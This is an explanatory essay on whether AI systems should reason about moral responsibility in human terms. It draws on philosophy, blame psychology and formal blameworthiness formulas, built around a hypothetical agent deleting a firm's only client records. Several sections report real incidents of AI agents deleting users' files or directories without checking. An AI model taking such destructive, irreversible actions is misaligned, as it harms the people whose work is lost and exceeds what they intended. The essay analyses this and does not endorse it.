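# Should AI systems reason about moral responsibility in human terms?

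## What does it mean to reason about responsibility in human terms?

Moral responsibility is the relation between people and their conduct that makes it fitting to praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes judging that someone is responsible from holding her responsible. Judging her responsible means crediting her with certain powers and tracing her behaviour to her use of them, while holding her responsible means responding as that judgement makes appropriate, usually with blame or praise. Both activities now involve AI systems. People ask chatbots who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and they hand work to agents, which are language models that use tools to act over several steps, for example by sending email or editing files. Whether such systems should judge conduct, including their own, as people do depends first on what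 people are doing when they judge.

### The deleted files

Suppose a small accounting firm runs a language model agent on its file server. The disk is nearly full, and an employee tells the agent to free some space. The agent searches for large files that nobody has opened in years, finds a folder called "old_scans" and deletes it. The scans turn out to be a client's only records, and the firm has no backup.

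Cases like this are now common in the news. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Anthropic's Claude wiped a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who later recovered them from Dropbox. Another Tom's Hardware report, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, described the loss of months of work after a company gave an agent access to its production server. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* points out that a chatbot's bad answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent with permission to delete can carry out the mistake itself.

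Four parties contributed to the loss at the accounting firm. For the agent, "knew" means only that the information was in the text it had processed.

| Party | Did | Knew | Could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Ran the delete command | The folder's name, size and dates, but not its contents or the lack of a backup | Opened a file, looked for a copy, asked first |
| User (the employee) | Gave a loose instruction | That client records sat somewhere on the disk | Named folders to leave alone, asked for a list |
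| Deploying company (the firm) | Let the agent delete anything on the server | That it kept no backups | Paid for backups, narrowed the agent's permissions |
| Developer | Trained and sold the model | From its own tests, that the model sometimes altered unrelated files | Built in a confirmation step before permanent deletions |

The developer's row resembles a real case. According to eWeek, OpenAI had found in testing that GPT-5.6 was somewhat more likely than GPT-5.5 to alter unrelated files during a task, though it called serious failures uncommon. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that after users lost files, OpenAI began steering people toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards. These changes show that a fix was possible, but only the earlier test results suggest that OpenAI had reason to look for one before users lost files.

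All four parties bear some causal responsibility, meaning that they helped bring about the loss, and the agent's share is the most direct. Blameworthiness, or deserving blame, also depends on what one knew, intended and could have done instead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect, so she may deserve no blame. Gabriel Lima and Meeyoung Cha list five conditions for blameworthiness: moral agency, causation, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. In *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020), they argue that an AI system meets only the causal condition.

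Blame is a response, and people can direct it at someone who does not deserve it. The client may shout at the employee simply because she answers the phone. Credit is the positive counterpart, and people give it less readily, since minor wrongs can earn blame while minimally decent behaviour seldom earns praise. If the agent had stopped to ask about the scans, probably nobody would have thanked it. An employee who had spent the previous year fighting her manager for a backup system might have deserved some credit.

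Answerability is another kind of responsibility, the duty to explain what happened and why. At the firm, the duty to explain to the client may fall on a director who was on holiday and did nothing wrong. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly, for responsibility that depends on a person's judgements about what was worth doing.

Legal liability concerns who must pay or put things right, and it can fall on a party that receives little blame. Lima and Cha cite the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, where the safety operator took most of the blame and Uber paid. Stan (2026) found in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law does not clearly establish who is liable for harm caused by autonomous agents.

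Ordinary people mix these notions together but often still divide responsibility sensibly. After Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted his files, one user quoted in the AI Incident Database divided responsibility between "the user for trusting it and the creator" for building it without guardrails. He assigned none to the tool, although it had issued the command. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where it seems unfair to blame anyone.

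### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that a person deserves praise or blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it.

On one traditional reading, control means that she could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked this reading in 1969 with a story that an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells. Jones is deciding whether to do something. Black wants him to do it and stands ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones goes ahead on his own, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. (Critics reply that Black can be sure of Jones's decision only if something already determines it, which begs the question against anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility.)

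John Fischer and Mark Ravizza used such cases to develop a different test, based on whether the process that produced the action responds to reasons. A hypnotised man fails because he would have done the same thing whatever reasons there were. A responsible person need not respond to every good reason, since otherwise no wrongdoer would be responsible. But the process behind her action must enable her to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and must be capable of leading her to act on them.

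Part of this test is unusually easy to run with a software agent. An engineer can restore the disk, rename the folder "client records, only copy", repeat the instruction and watch what happens. If the agent stops, its behaviour depends on the kind of reason that ought to stop it. If it deletes the folder whatever the name, it looks more like the hypnotised man. Fischer and Ravizza also required that the process be the agent's own, in a sense that depends on its history, and renaming the folder doesn't test this.

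Knowledge has been the harder condition to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. For John to deserve blame, it seems he must have been aware of what he was doing, why it was wrong, what might result, and some permissible alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was not aware that he was starting a treadmill. The agent on the server is in much the same position, because it had information that it was deleting old scans but none that it was destroying a client's records.

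Ignorance does not always excuse John. If he walked past a sign that explained the button, most philosophers would say his ignorance was his own fault. Holly Smith called such a lapse a "benighting act", meaning an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. The agent would commit a similar lapse if it deleted a folder without opening any of the files in it.

Michael Zimmerman extended this line of thought into a challenge to blame in general. He argued that John deserves blame for ignoring the sign only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he did not know, the fault must lie in an earlier lapse, and the same question arises about that lapse. People rarely neglect things in full awareness that they are doing wrong, so very few would deserve blame for harm they did in ignorance. His opponents reply that the awareness need not be conscious at the moment of acting. For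 example, a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy.

An agent could easily end up in the babysitter's position. Suppose the employee mentioned early in the job that the scans belonged to a client, and forty steps later the agent deleted them anyway. The information was available to the agent but did not affect what it did. Philosophers who agree about the babysitter might well disagree about the agent, and humans have not settled on a standard for such cases that a machine could apply.

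Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1957) distinguishes two ways to defend an act that looks bad. A justification denies that the act was wrong, while an excuse denies that the person was responsible for it. A partial excuse only reduces the blame. Deleting the scans might have been right if the server had been minutes from crashing and taking the payroll with it, and nothing else could have been cleared in time. Saying so would be a justification. Saying that nothing in the folder's name suggested client records is an excuse, because the deletion would still be wrong.

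The legal philosopher Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, treats justifications and excuses as ways of giving a rational explanation of oneself. Someone who offers a justification claims that opposing reasons did not defeat the reasons she acted on. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that her reasons fell short and explains herself less directly. This helps show how someone can be answerable without being to blame, since a director with a complete justification still had to come and give it.

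### Responsibility as a practice

If responsibility depends on control and knowledge, it seems to be a fact that one checks before blaming anybody. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the Oxford philosopher Strawson (1962) started instead with the act of blaming. He observed that if someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent him more for the contempt. Similarly, gratitude is called for when someone meant to benefit me, but not when the benefit was a side effect of his other plans.

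Strawson called responses such as resentment, indignation and guilt reactive attitudes. He thought they expressed a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill. When someone seems to flout that demand, the victim may feel resentment, onlookers may feel indignation, and the offender may feel guilt or remorse. On this view, holding people responsible largely consists of being prone to these attitudes and making the demand they express.

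The account also explains why pleas work in different ways. Someone who says "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" is asking the victim to drop her resentment over this injury but keep treating the offender as a responsible person. Someone who says "He's only a child" is asking her to stop seeing him, at least for now, as someone to resent at all. Later philosophers call the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward an exempt person, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson wrote that one can fight such a person but "cannot quarrel with him".

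People already mix these two attitudes when they talk about agents. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on the GPT-5.6 deletions. The model had tried to redefine the setting that points to a user's home directory, and deleted the directory instead. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". That is an excuse of the "He didn't mean to" sort, which in Strawson's scheme presupposes someone whom one could otherwise resent. Yet OpenAI's practical response, which was to add safeguards and change permissions, reflected an entirely objective attitude. Claude went further with Baude and told him, as Tom's Hardware quoted it, "You're right to be angry." Claude was accepting resentment for which it may not be a fit target. These models can plainly use the vocabulary of responsibility, but its use does not show that anyone has settled who was responsible.

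Strawson was writing against philosophers who justified blame by its effects. Moritz Schlick had argued that asking who is responsible just means asking whom to reward or punish in order to change behaviour. On Schlick's view, blaming an agent would be a roundabout way of retraining it. R. Jay Wallace objected that such theories leave out the attitude in blame, which is directed at a particular person for something she has done. An engineer who retrains the agent may prevent another deletion without resolving the client's complaint about the last one.

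If being responsible is just being a proper target of a community's attitudes, as Strawson's account holds, it is hard to explain how a whole community could blame the wrong people. This weakness matters to anyone who wants a machine to copy the human practice of holding people responsible. Wallace answered that the practice includes a commitment to fairness, which people can use to criticise it from within. If he is right, a system that learned only whom people tend to blame would miss the part of the practice that lets people correct it.

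### Predicting, judging and acting

A system could reason about responsibility without being responsible for anything. It might sort excuses from justifications, take into account that the firm kept no backups, and weigh the employee's loose instruction against the developer's test results, and it might still make no sense to resent the system. But many philosophers hold that being responsible requires moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations, so skill at such reasoning would be part of what a responsible system needs. That skill might not be enough. An idealised psychopath, on one reading, knows what morality requires and does not care, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether he deserves blame.

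Asking an AI system to reason about responsibility "in human terms" can mean making one or more of three demands, and people often shift between them when they argue about the subject.

One meaning is that the system can predict human judgements. After the deletion, for example, it should be able to predict that the client will be angrier at the firm than at the employee, or that a prompt admission will make him less angry. It can predict these judgements without agreeing with them.

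Reasoning about responsibility in human terms can also mean that an AI system makes the same judgements people do. When asked who deserves blame for the lost records, it gives the answer people would give on reflection, for similar reasons and as its own verdict.

The last demand is that the agent act on those judgements. It would look for a second copy before deleting, because carelessly destroying the only copy would be a fault. If a loss still occurred, it would report the loss without waiting for someone to discover it, and it would not present an excuse as a justification.

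People often have one of these abilities without the others. A con man predicts very well which excuse will work. Someone persuaded by Zimmerman will expect most people to blame the forgetful babysitter, but will think those people are mistaken. Many people correctly judge that their own conduct is wrong and continue anyway. Conversely, a hard-coded rule blocking unconfirmed deletions would make the agent behave carefully without judging anything.

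They also need different tests. Much of the evidence about human blame comes from vignette studies, in which people rate short scenarios while the researcher varies one detail at a time. Half the readers might be told the folder was called "old_scans" and half that it was called "client_records", and any difference in their ratings would show how much the label matters to them. Researchers can give a language model the same text. Asking it how most people would rate the employee tests prediction. Asking how much blame she deserves comes closer to testing judgement, although the model may answer by predicting what people would say. To test what the model does when it has a full disk and permission to delete, researchers have to give it the tools and observe its actions.

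## How do people assign blame and credit?

When the accounting firm's client learns that his records are gone, he will probably blame somebody within seconds. Psychologists disagree about how much reasoning goes into such a judgement and how good that reasoning is. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes one of the most detailed accounts, the path model, in which people settle a series of questions, usually in a fixed order, before they blame anyone.

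### The path model

Blame starts with an event that breaks some norm. The client finds his scans missing and thinks this is bad, but he has not yet blamed anyone. Next he looks for a person or group that caused the loss. If lightning had destroyed the server, he might be angry or miserable, but he would have nobody to blame.

If somebody caused the loss, people ask whether that person did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, they consider the reasons behind it and assign less blame if those reasons justify it. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the person should have prevented the loss and whether the person could have, which includes being able to foresee it. The model predicts blame for an unintentional harm only if both answers are yes.

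At the firm, the client's judgement of the software agent depends a lot on how he describes what happened. The agent intentionally deleted the folder "old_scans" because the employee had asked for space, but it did not intentionally destroy the client's only records. If the client describes the event as the destruction of his records, he would ask whether the agent should have checked the folder and whether it could have. Checking seems a fair demand on anyone with the power to delete things permanently, and the agent could have checked by opening a file. That would be enough for blame if the agent is the sort of thing people can blame. Malle and colleagues restrict blame to those who can understand norms, remember them and change their behaviour to fit. Infants don't meet this condition, and a language model may or may not.

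The firm never touched the folder, but people accept that neglect can cause harm. When a loose pit bull bites a child, they blame the owner because a leash would have prevented the bite. The firm had a duty to look after its clients' records and could have paid for backups, so people would probably blame it too. The employee could have asked for a list of files first, but whether she had a duty to do so depends on her job and on what anyone had told her about backups. The developer's duty is also unclear, although its test results make it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen such a deletion.

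Malle and colleagues think people keep track of these questions because blaming is risky and other people demand grounds for it. Someone can call an act "just wrong" without giving a reason, but it would be much stranger to say that a man deserves blame and then admit to having no idea why.

Guglielmo and Malle tested the order in which people seek information about bad events by describing such events and letting people ask whatever they wanted. People who knew only that the event had happened mostly asked about its cause. Those who knew that someone had caused it mostly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional mostly asked about the reasons. In a second version, the researchers offered pieces of information, and the same order appeared even when people had two seconds to accept or refuse each one. Monroe and Malle tested whether people consider reasons when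 an act is intentional and preventability when it is not. Most people who read that Eric broke Monica's arm assumed it was an accident. Those who then learned his reason for doing it had to start treating it as intentional, and they took longer to revise their blame than those who learned whether he could have prevented it.

These results support the model, though they come from the people who proposed it. Most studies also use stories in which the duty to prevent harm is obvious, so there is little direct evidence about how duty affects blame. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman replied that people may go back and forth between blame, causes and thoughts about what might have happened instead.

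The question about capacity refines older work by the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who tied blame to whether a person could control the cause of a bad outcome. People tend not to blame someone for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition, but they may if changing their diet would still have helped. Malle and colleagues object that control over the cause is too broad a test. For example, Jesse mentions at a party how healthy his 80-year-old father is, which makes Gina very sad because her own father has just died at that age. Jesse controlled what he said, but few people would blame him, because he didn't know about the death and could not have prevented her sadness.

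Weiner also argued that people feel sympathy for someone whose trouble was beyond her control, which makes them more willing to help, and anger at someone who could have avoided it, which makes them less willing. A student who asks to borrow lecture notes because of an eye problem is more likely to get them than one who skipped class to go to the beach.

### Wrongness, blame and luck

People often give different answers when asked how wrong an act was and how much blame it deserves. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men who drink at a bar and then lose control of their cars on snowy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. Under Massachusetts law as Cushman described it, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison, although they seem to have behaved equally badly.

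To find out what drives such judgements, Cushman wrote stories in which he separately varied what a person believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she either wants this to happen or doesn't. Then the metal burns the partner's hand, or the partner happens to let go in time. Volunteers on a website each read eight stories and answered the same question about all of them, with 160 people assigned to each question. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

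| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Jenny's beliefs had the largest effect on people's answers to every question. The outcome hardly affected how wrong people thought she was, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. People blamed her a little even for a burn she neither wanted nor expected.

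Cushman concluded that people judge blame through two competing processes. In one, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from the act and consider the state of mind behind it. He tested an odd prediction of this account in a third experiment. Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. People blamed Jenny less in this case than when nobody got burned. On Cushman's account, people look for the cause of the burn and find that it wasn't Jenny, which offsets some of the blame for what she tried to do. This difference seems hard to defend on reflection, since her attempt was the same both times.

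People tend to blame the same choice more when it turns out badly, which psychologists call the "outcome effect". The effect is often small. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Jennifer Robbennolt that found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame. They also argue that much of the effect is reasonable, because worse accidents usually do involve more carelessness. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, reviewed the later evidence and agreed that people infer negligence from bad outcomes. But they reported that outcomes can also affect judgements directly, especially about punishment, even after researchers account for perceived negligence. They cite, among other work, two experiments by Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*.

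Suppose a second accounting firm gave the same agent the same instruction and lost an identical folder, also without a backup, but the client turned out to have the paper originals in his attic. Most people would probably blame the second firm less. Anyone who knows that the two firms acted alike can't justify this difference by inferring that the first firm was more careless.

Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, after a 1976 exchange between Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel pointed out that most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what she couldn't control, yet they break this principle whenever they blame Peter more than Hal. He thought ignoring outcomes would not fix the problem, because luck also affects which temptations a person faces and what temperament she has. A man who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have led a quiet life if he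 had emigrated to Argentina a few years earlier. If people discounted everything that depends on luck, almost nothing would be left to blame anyone for.

Williams was more interested in the perspective of the person who did the harm. He described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, which Williams called agent-regret. Other people will tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

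Michael Zimmerman's solution is that Peter is to blame for more things than Hal, because he is to blame for a death, but is no more blameworthy than Hal. On this view, the two firms would deserve equally harsh criticism, although one is to blame for a much larger loss. This fits how people in Cushman's experiments rated wrongness but conflicts with how they rated blame, so a system that adopted Zimmerman's view would depart from ordinary practice.

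### Side effects, omissions and praise

In the path model, people judge intention before they judge blame. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found a pattern that seems to reverse this order. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme. Half read that the programme would raise profits and harm the environment, and that the chairman said he didn't care at all about the environment and only wanted the profit. The rest read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the first group, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the second group said he helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 other people with a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his order puts soldiers into the line of fire or takes them out of it.

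This is called the side-effect effect. The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, so people seem to judge whether he brought about the effect intentionally by whether it was good or bad. Malle and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question is responsible for this result. When Guglielmo and Malle let people pick the most accurate description of what the chairman did, only 1% chose "intentionally" and 86% chose "knowingly". People who have to answer yes or no may say "intentionally" to avoid letting him off.

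That reply explains how people use the word better than it explains how they assign blame. Across both of Knobe's experiments, people rated the blame deserved for causing harm at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise deserved for doing good at 1.4. There is a fairly good case for this difference, because not caring whether one does harm is a fault, but someone who does good without caring about it shows little virtue.

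Praise generally follows somewhat different rules from blame. Kupfer and colleagues report that people blame someone much less for a bad outcome she could not control, but do not reduce praise in the same way when the outcome is good. An employee who saved the client's scans by copying the wrong folder might well be thanked for it. People also praise altruistic help more than self-serving help, which may be why the chairman got so little praise. The reviewers suggest that people are stricter about evidence for blame because blame does harm and can provoke retaliation, whereas praise does little harm and rarely upsets anyone.

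People also tend to blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. In an often-used story, a tennis player wants his opponent to be ill before their match. He either recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to, or keeps quiet when the opponent orders it. His aim and the result are the same in both cases, but people blame him less for keeping quiet.

Malle and colleagues doubt that there is a single explanation. It may be less clear that the player broke a norm by saying nothing. The opponent also helped cause his own illness by ordering the dish, and the player's silence may not have been a choice. If they are right, the difference in blame should shrink when someone has a clear duty to act. People readily blame those who fail to report suspected child abuse, and the firm could expect little leniency just because its fault was a failure to act on backups.

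### Skill or error?

In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) agrees that people consider causes, intentions and foresight, but he thinks their first reactions distort what they find. They react immediately to the harm and to the people involved, including irrelevant things like looks and reputation. If the reaction is negative, they engage in what he calls blame validation, in which they exaggerate how much control the person had, accept weaker evidence, or look for facts that support the blame. A client who already disliked the employee might conclude that she "must have known" about the scans.

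Alicke's best-known evidence is a 1992 study about a driver who causes an accident while speeding home. Participants judged him more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have imagined the man with the cocaine driving faster or paying less attention, but nobody measured whether they did.

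In another of Alicke's stories, a homeowner finds a man going through his daughter's dresser and shoots him dead. People blamed the homeowner less if the man was a burglar with a long record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend picking up some clothes. Some studies of this kind also included people who never learned who the victim was. They typically blamed the shooter about as much as people who learned that the victim was innocent, so the difference came from leniency when the victim turned out to be a criminal, which a wish to blame does not explain. The leniency could still be a mistake, since the homeowner knew the same things in both versions.

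Monroe and Malle tested more directly whether people want to blame. If they do, they should raise their blame readily when they hear something damning and lower it reluctantly when they hear an excuse. In four studies, people adjusted their blame about as much in both directions.

Monroe and Malle's later work makes people look less fair. According to Kupfer and colleagues, they found in 2019 that strong political partisans in the United States gave less weight to excuses and justifications when the wrongdoer was on the other side. Kupfer and colleagues also describe experiments in which people judged while doing another demanding task. They could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they judged the accidents more harshly than usual. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggested that victim blaming may be another exception to standard models. Malle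 and colleagues themselves mention a finding that people who see rape as a sexual act rather than an act of violence treat the victim as more of a cause of it.

We can call these judgements distorted only if we have a standard for undistorted ones. Alicke takes his from philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, who disagree with each other. In a scenario from a study by Janice Nadler and Mary-Hunter McDonnell, oxygen tanks explode in Sam Norton's shed and kill a teenager. People blamed Norton more if he kept the oxygen to give illegally to football players, and less if he kept it for his sick daughter. This looks like bias if only the danger should count, but under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, courts should also consider why someone took a risk. The partisan result is much harder to defend, because few moral or legal standards would make the weight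 of an excuse depend on how the wrongdoer votes.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and prejudice can affect every step of the path, and Alicke accepts that people consciously weigh the proper evidence. They disagree about how often emotion and prejudice interfere with that weighing, which seems to depend on who is judging whom.

### Differences between cultures

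Most of these experiments used participants from the United States or Europe. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) covered 322 people in ten societies. Eight were communities that live by hunting and gathering, herding or small-scale farming, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Each participant heard four stories from a set about theft, hitting someone, poisoning a well and eating forbidden food.

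Overall, people judged deliberate or motivated acts more severely, with about five times the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale. Intent made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. It multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for breaking a food taboo.

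Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, note that people in Los Angeles treated a reasonable mistake as an almost complete excuse, while people in most of the other societies did not. In some places, people thought a man who put poison in a well, thinking the substance was harmless, was as bad or nearly as bad as one who knew it was poison. People there might also give little weight to the excuse that the deleted files were in a folder called "old_scans".

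Cultures that disregard what people think and intend in some cases still consider it in others. Barrett and Saxe point out that every society in the sample accepted self-defence and necessity as reducing blame. Astuti and Bloch (2015) found in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet the same people distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Americans also set intentions aside in some cases, as when the law makes the owner of a wild animal pay for any injury it causes.

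Barrett and Saxe suggest that some apparent disagreements about intention are really disagreements about how much care people should take. People who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything into a shared well, even if the person doing it honestly believes it is harmless. Similarly, two people could agree that honest mistakes are an excuse and still disagree about the firm's agent, because one of them thinks nobody should delete a file without opening it.

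People also judge differently depending on what the judgement is for. Village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea often order compensation without asking about intentions, because they aim to restore peace. They pass serious or repeat offenders on to formal courts, which do consider intentions. American law similarly distinguishes damages that compensate a victim from damages that punish a wrongdoer.

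Blame also varies with age within a single society. Kupfer and colleagues report that children of about three often blame people as much for accidents as for deliberate harm, and that people over 60 again judge accidents more harshly, partly because they see more negligence in them. A system that tries to match "human" blame therefore has to match a particular group judging for a particular purpose. Even American college students, who supply many of the judgements in this literature, hold a truck driver more liable for hitting a cyclist when the trip was for business. They would presumably judge the accounting firm more harshly than a man who lost a friend's photographs by letting an agent tidy his own laptop.

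## Can a machine compute blameworthiness?

People can argue about the deleted scans without saying how much weight they give to carelessness, cost or bad luck, but a program needs a number for each. Computer scientists have therefore tried to define cause, blame and intention precisely enough for a machine to apply them. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has supplied the facts and the numbers, and most of the disagreement is about which facts and numbers to supply.

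### What counts as a cause

Most of these definitions rely on structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. A small model of the accounting firm might have three variables: whether the agent deletes the folder, whether the firm has a backup, and whether the client loses his records. Its one equation is that the client loses his records if the agent deletes the folder and there is no backup. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we change one variable directly and recalculate those that depend on it. The records survive if the agent doesn't delete the folder or if the firm has a backup, so the deletion and the missing backup both made a difference.

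An action can cause an outcome that would have happened without it, so a cause can't be defined as anything without which the outcome would not have happened. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a standard example to show this. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken anyway.

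Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this by allowing some of the facts to stay fixed. Billy did not actually throw. If we keep that fact as it is and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. Their full test has three conditions:

- The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- For some set of other variables, possibly empty, holding them at their actual values and changing the cause would have prevented the outcome.
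- The cause includes nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could count as the cause of a fire.

The test also works for Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith, and Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't poisoned him. If we hold fixed that Black never stepped in, Smith would have survived without the poison, so Jones caused his death.

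### The degree of blameworthiness

Causal responsibility is not enough for blame, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also measure how much someone could have reduced the chance of a bad outcome, and what they would have had to give up to do so. Bob, for example, could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His choice determined whether Tom lived, but people don't usually blame someone for not sacrificing their own life.

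Suppose someone did a when she could have done a′, and φ is the bad outcome. Let δ be how much likelier a made φ than a′ would have, counted as 0 if a did not make it likelier. Let c(a) and c(a′) be the costs of the two actions. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

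The overall degree is the highest result for any alternative. If an alternative would have cost no more than what she did, the fraction is 1 and the degree is δ. The fraction shrinks as the alternative's cost rises above that.

Here are some invented numbers for the agent that deleted "old_scans" without looking inside.

| Option | Chance of loss | Cost | Result when N = 10 | Result when N = 100 |
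|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.30 | 0 | | |
| Check the folder first | 0.02 | 1 | 0.28 × 9/10 = 0.252 | 0.28 × 99/100 = 0.277 |
| Ask the owner | 0 | 4 | 0.30 × 6/10 = 0.18 | 0.30 × 96/100 = 0.288 |

With N at 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.252 and comes from the comparison with checking. With N at 100, it is 0.288 and comes from the comparison with asking. As N rises past 46, the agent's main fault changes from not checking to not asking, though the degree changes little. The theory does not fix N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the effect of cost "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation.

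The result also depends on which alternatives someone lists. If the agent had no permission to open files, checking is no longer an option and the degree (with N at 10) falls to 0.18. If an engineer points out that the agent could have moved the folder to a spare drive, with no risk and at a cost of 0.5, the degree rises to 0.285. This is partly reasonable, since people also blame someone less when they had no better option. But someone still has to decide whether to list an option that never occurred to anyone.

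The degree of blameworthiness also depends on whose probabilities we use. A drunk driver may believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone. A doctor may think that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning about patients with heart conditions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would reject both estimates and judge the doctor by the one he should have had, if he had read the literature. Likewise, the 0.30 in the table is the risk a careful agent would have estimated for an unopened folder. If the agent had put the risk at 0.01 and we accepted that estimate, its degree of blameworthiness could not exceed 0.01.

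The degree of blameworthiness doesn't depend on whether the client lost anything. If he had paper originals in his attic, it would still be 0.252, because the definition uses only what was likely before the agent acted. In this respect, the degree is more like people's ratings of wrongness in Cushman's experiments than their ratings of blame. Ignoring the outcome suits an agent that is still deciding what to do, since it can't know the outcome yet.

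In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) built the formula into a program that learned its probabilities from data. In one test, they surveyed people about a runaway train heading for one group of people, with others on a side track. Flipping a switch would divert the train with probability 0.6. Pushing whoever was on the side track in front of the train would work with probability 0.8, and jumping in front of it oneself would save everyone else for certain. With five people on the main track, the program gave someone who flipped the switch a blameworthiness score of 0.307 for the deaths of those five. Pushing would have lowered the risk to the five by only 0.2 compared with flipping the switch, so the score must come from the comparison with jumping.

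Bob's case was supposed to rule out this sort of blame. It still arises because Hammond and Belle's measure of cost includes every good or bad consequence of an action, so the lives saved by jumping offset much of the loss of one's own life. They also admit that such scores would be very hard to check without an extensive survey of human opinion.

Praise needs a different formula. Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, but nobody praises him for that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praised action with a default, usually doing nothing. They give more praise for efforts that demand more of the person and none for unintended results. An employee who saved the client's scans by copying the wrong folder would score zero, even if the client thanked her.

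### Defining intention

The degree of blameworthiness does not account for intention, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have had no reason to act had it been certain to happen anyway.

They test this on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If the man were going to die whatever she did, she would still pull the lever to save the five, so she doesn't intend his death. If the five were going to survive whatever she did, she would have no reason to pull it, so she does intend to save them.

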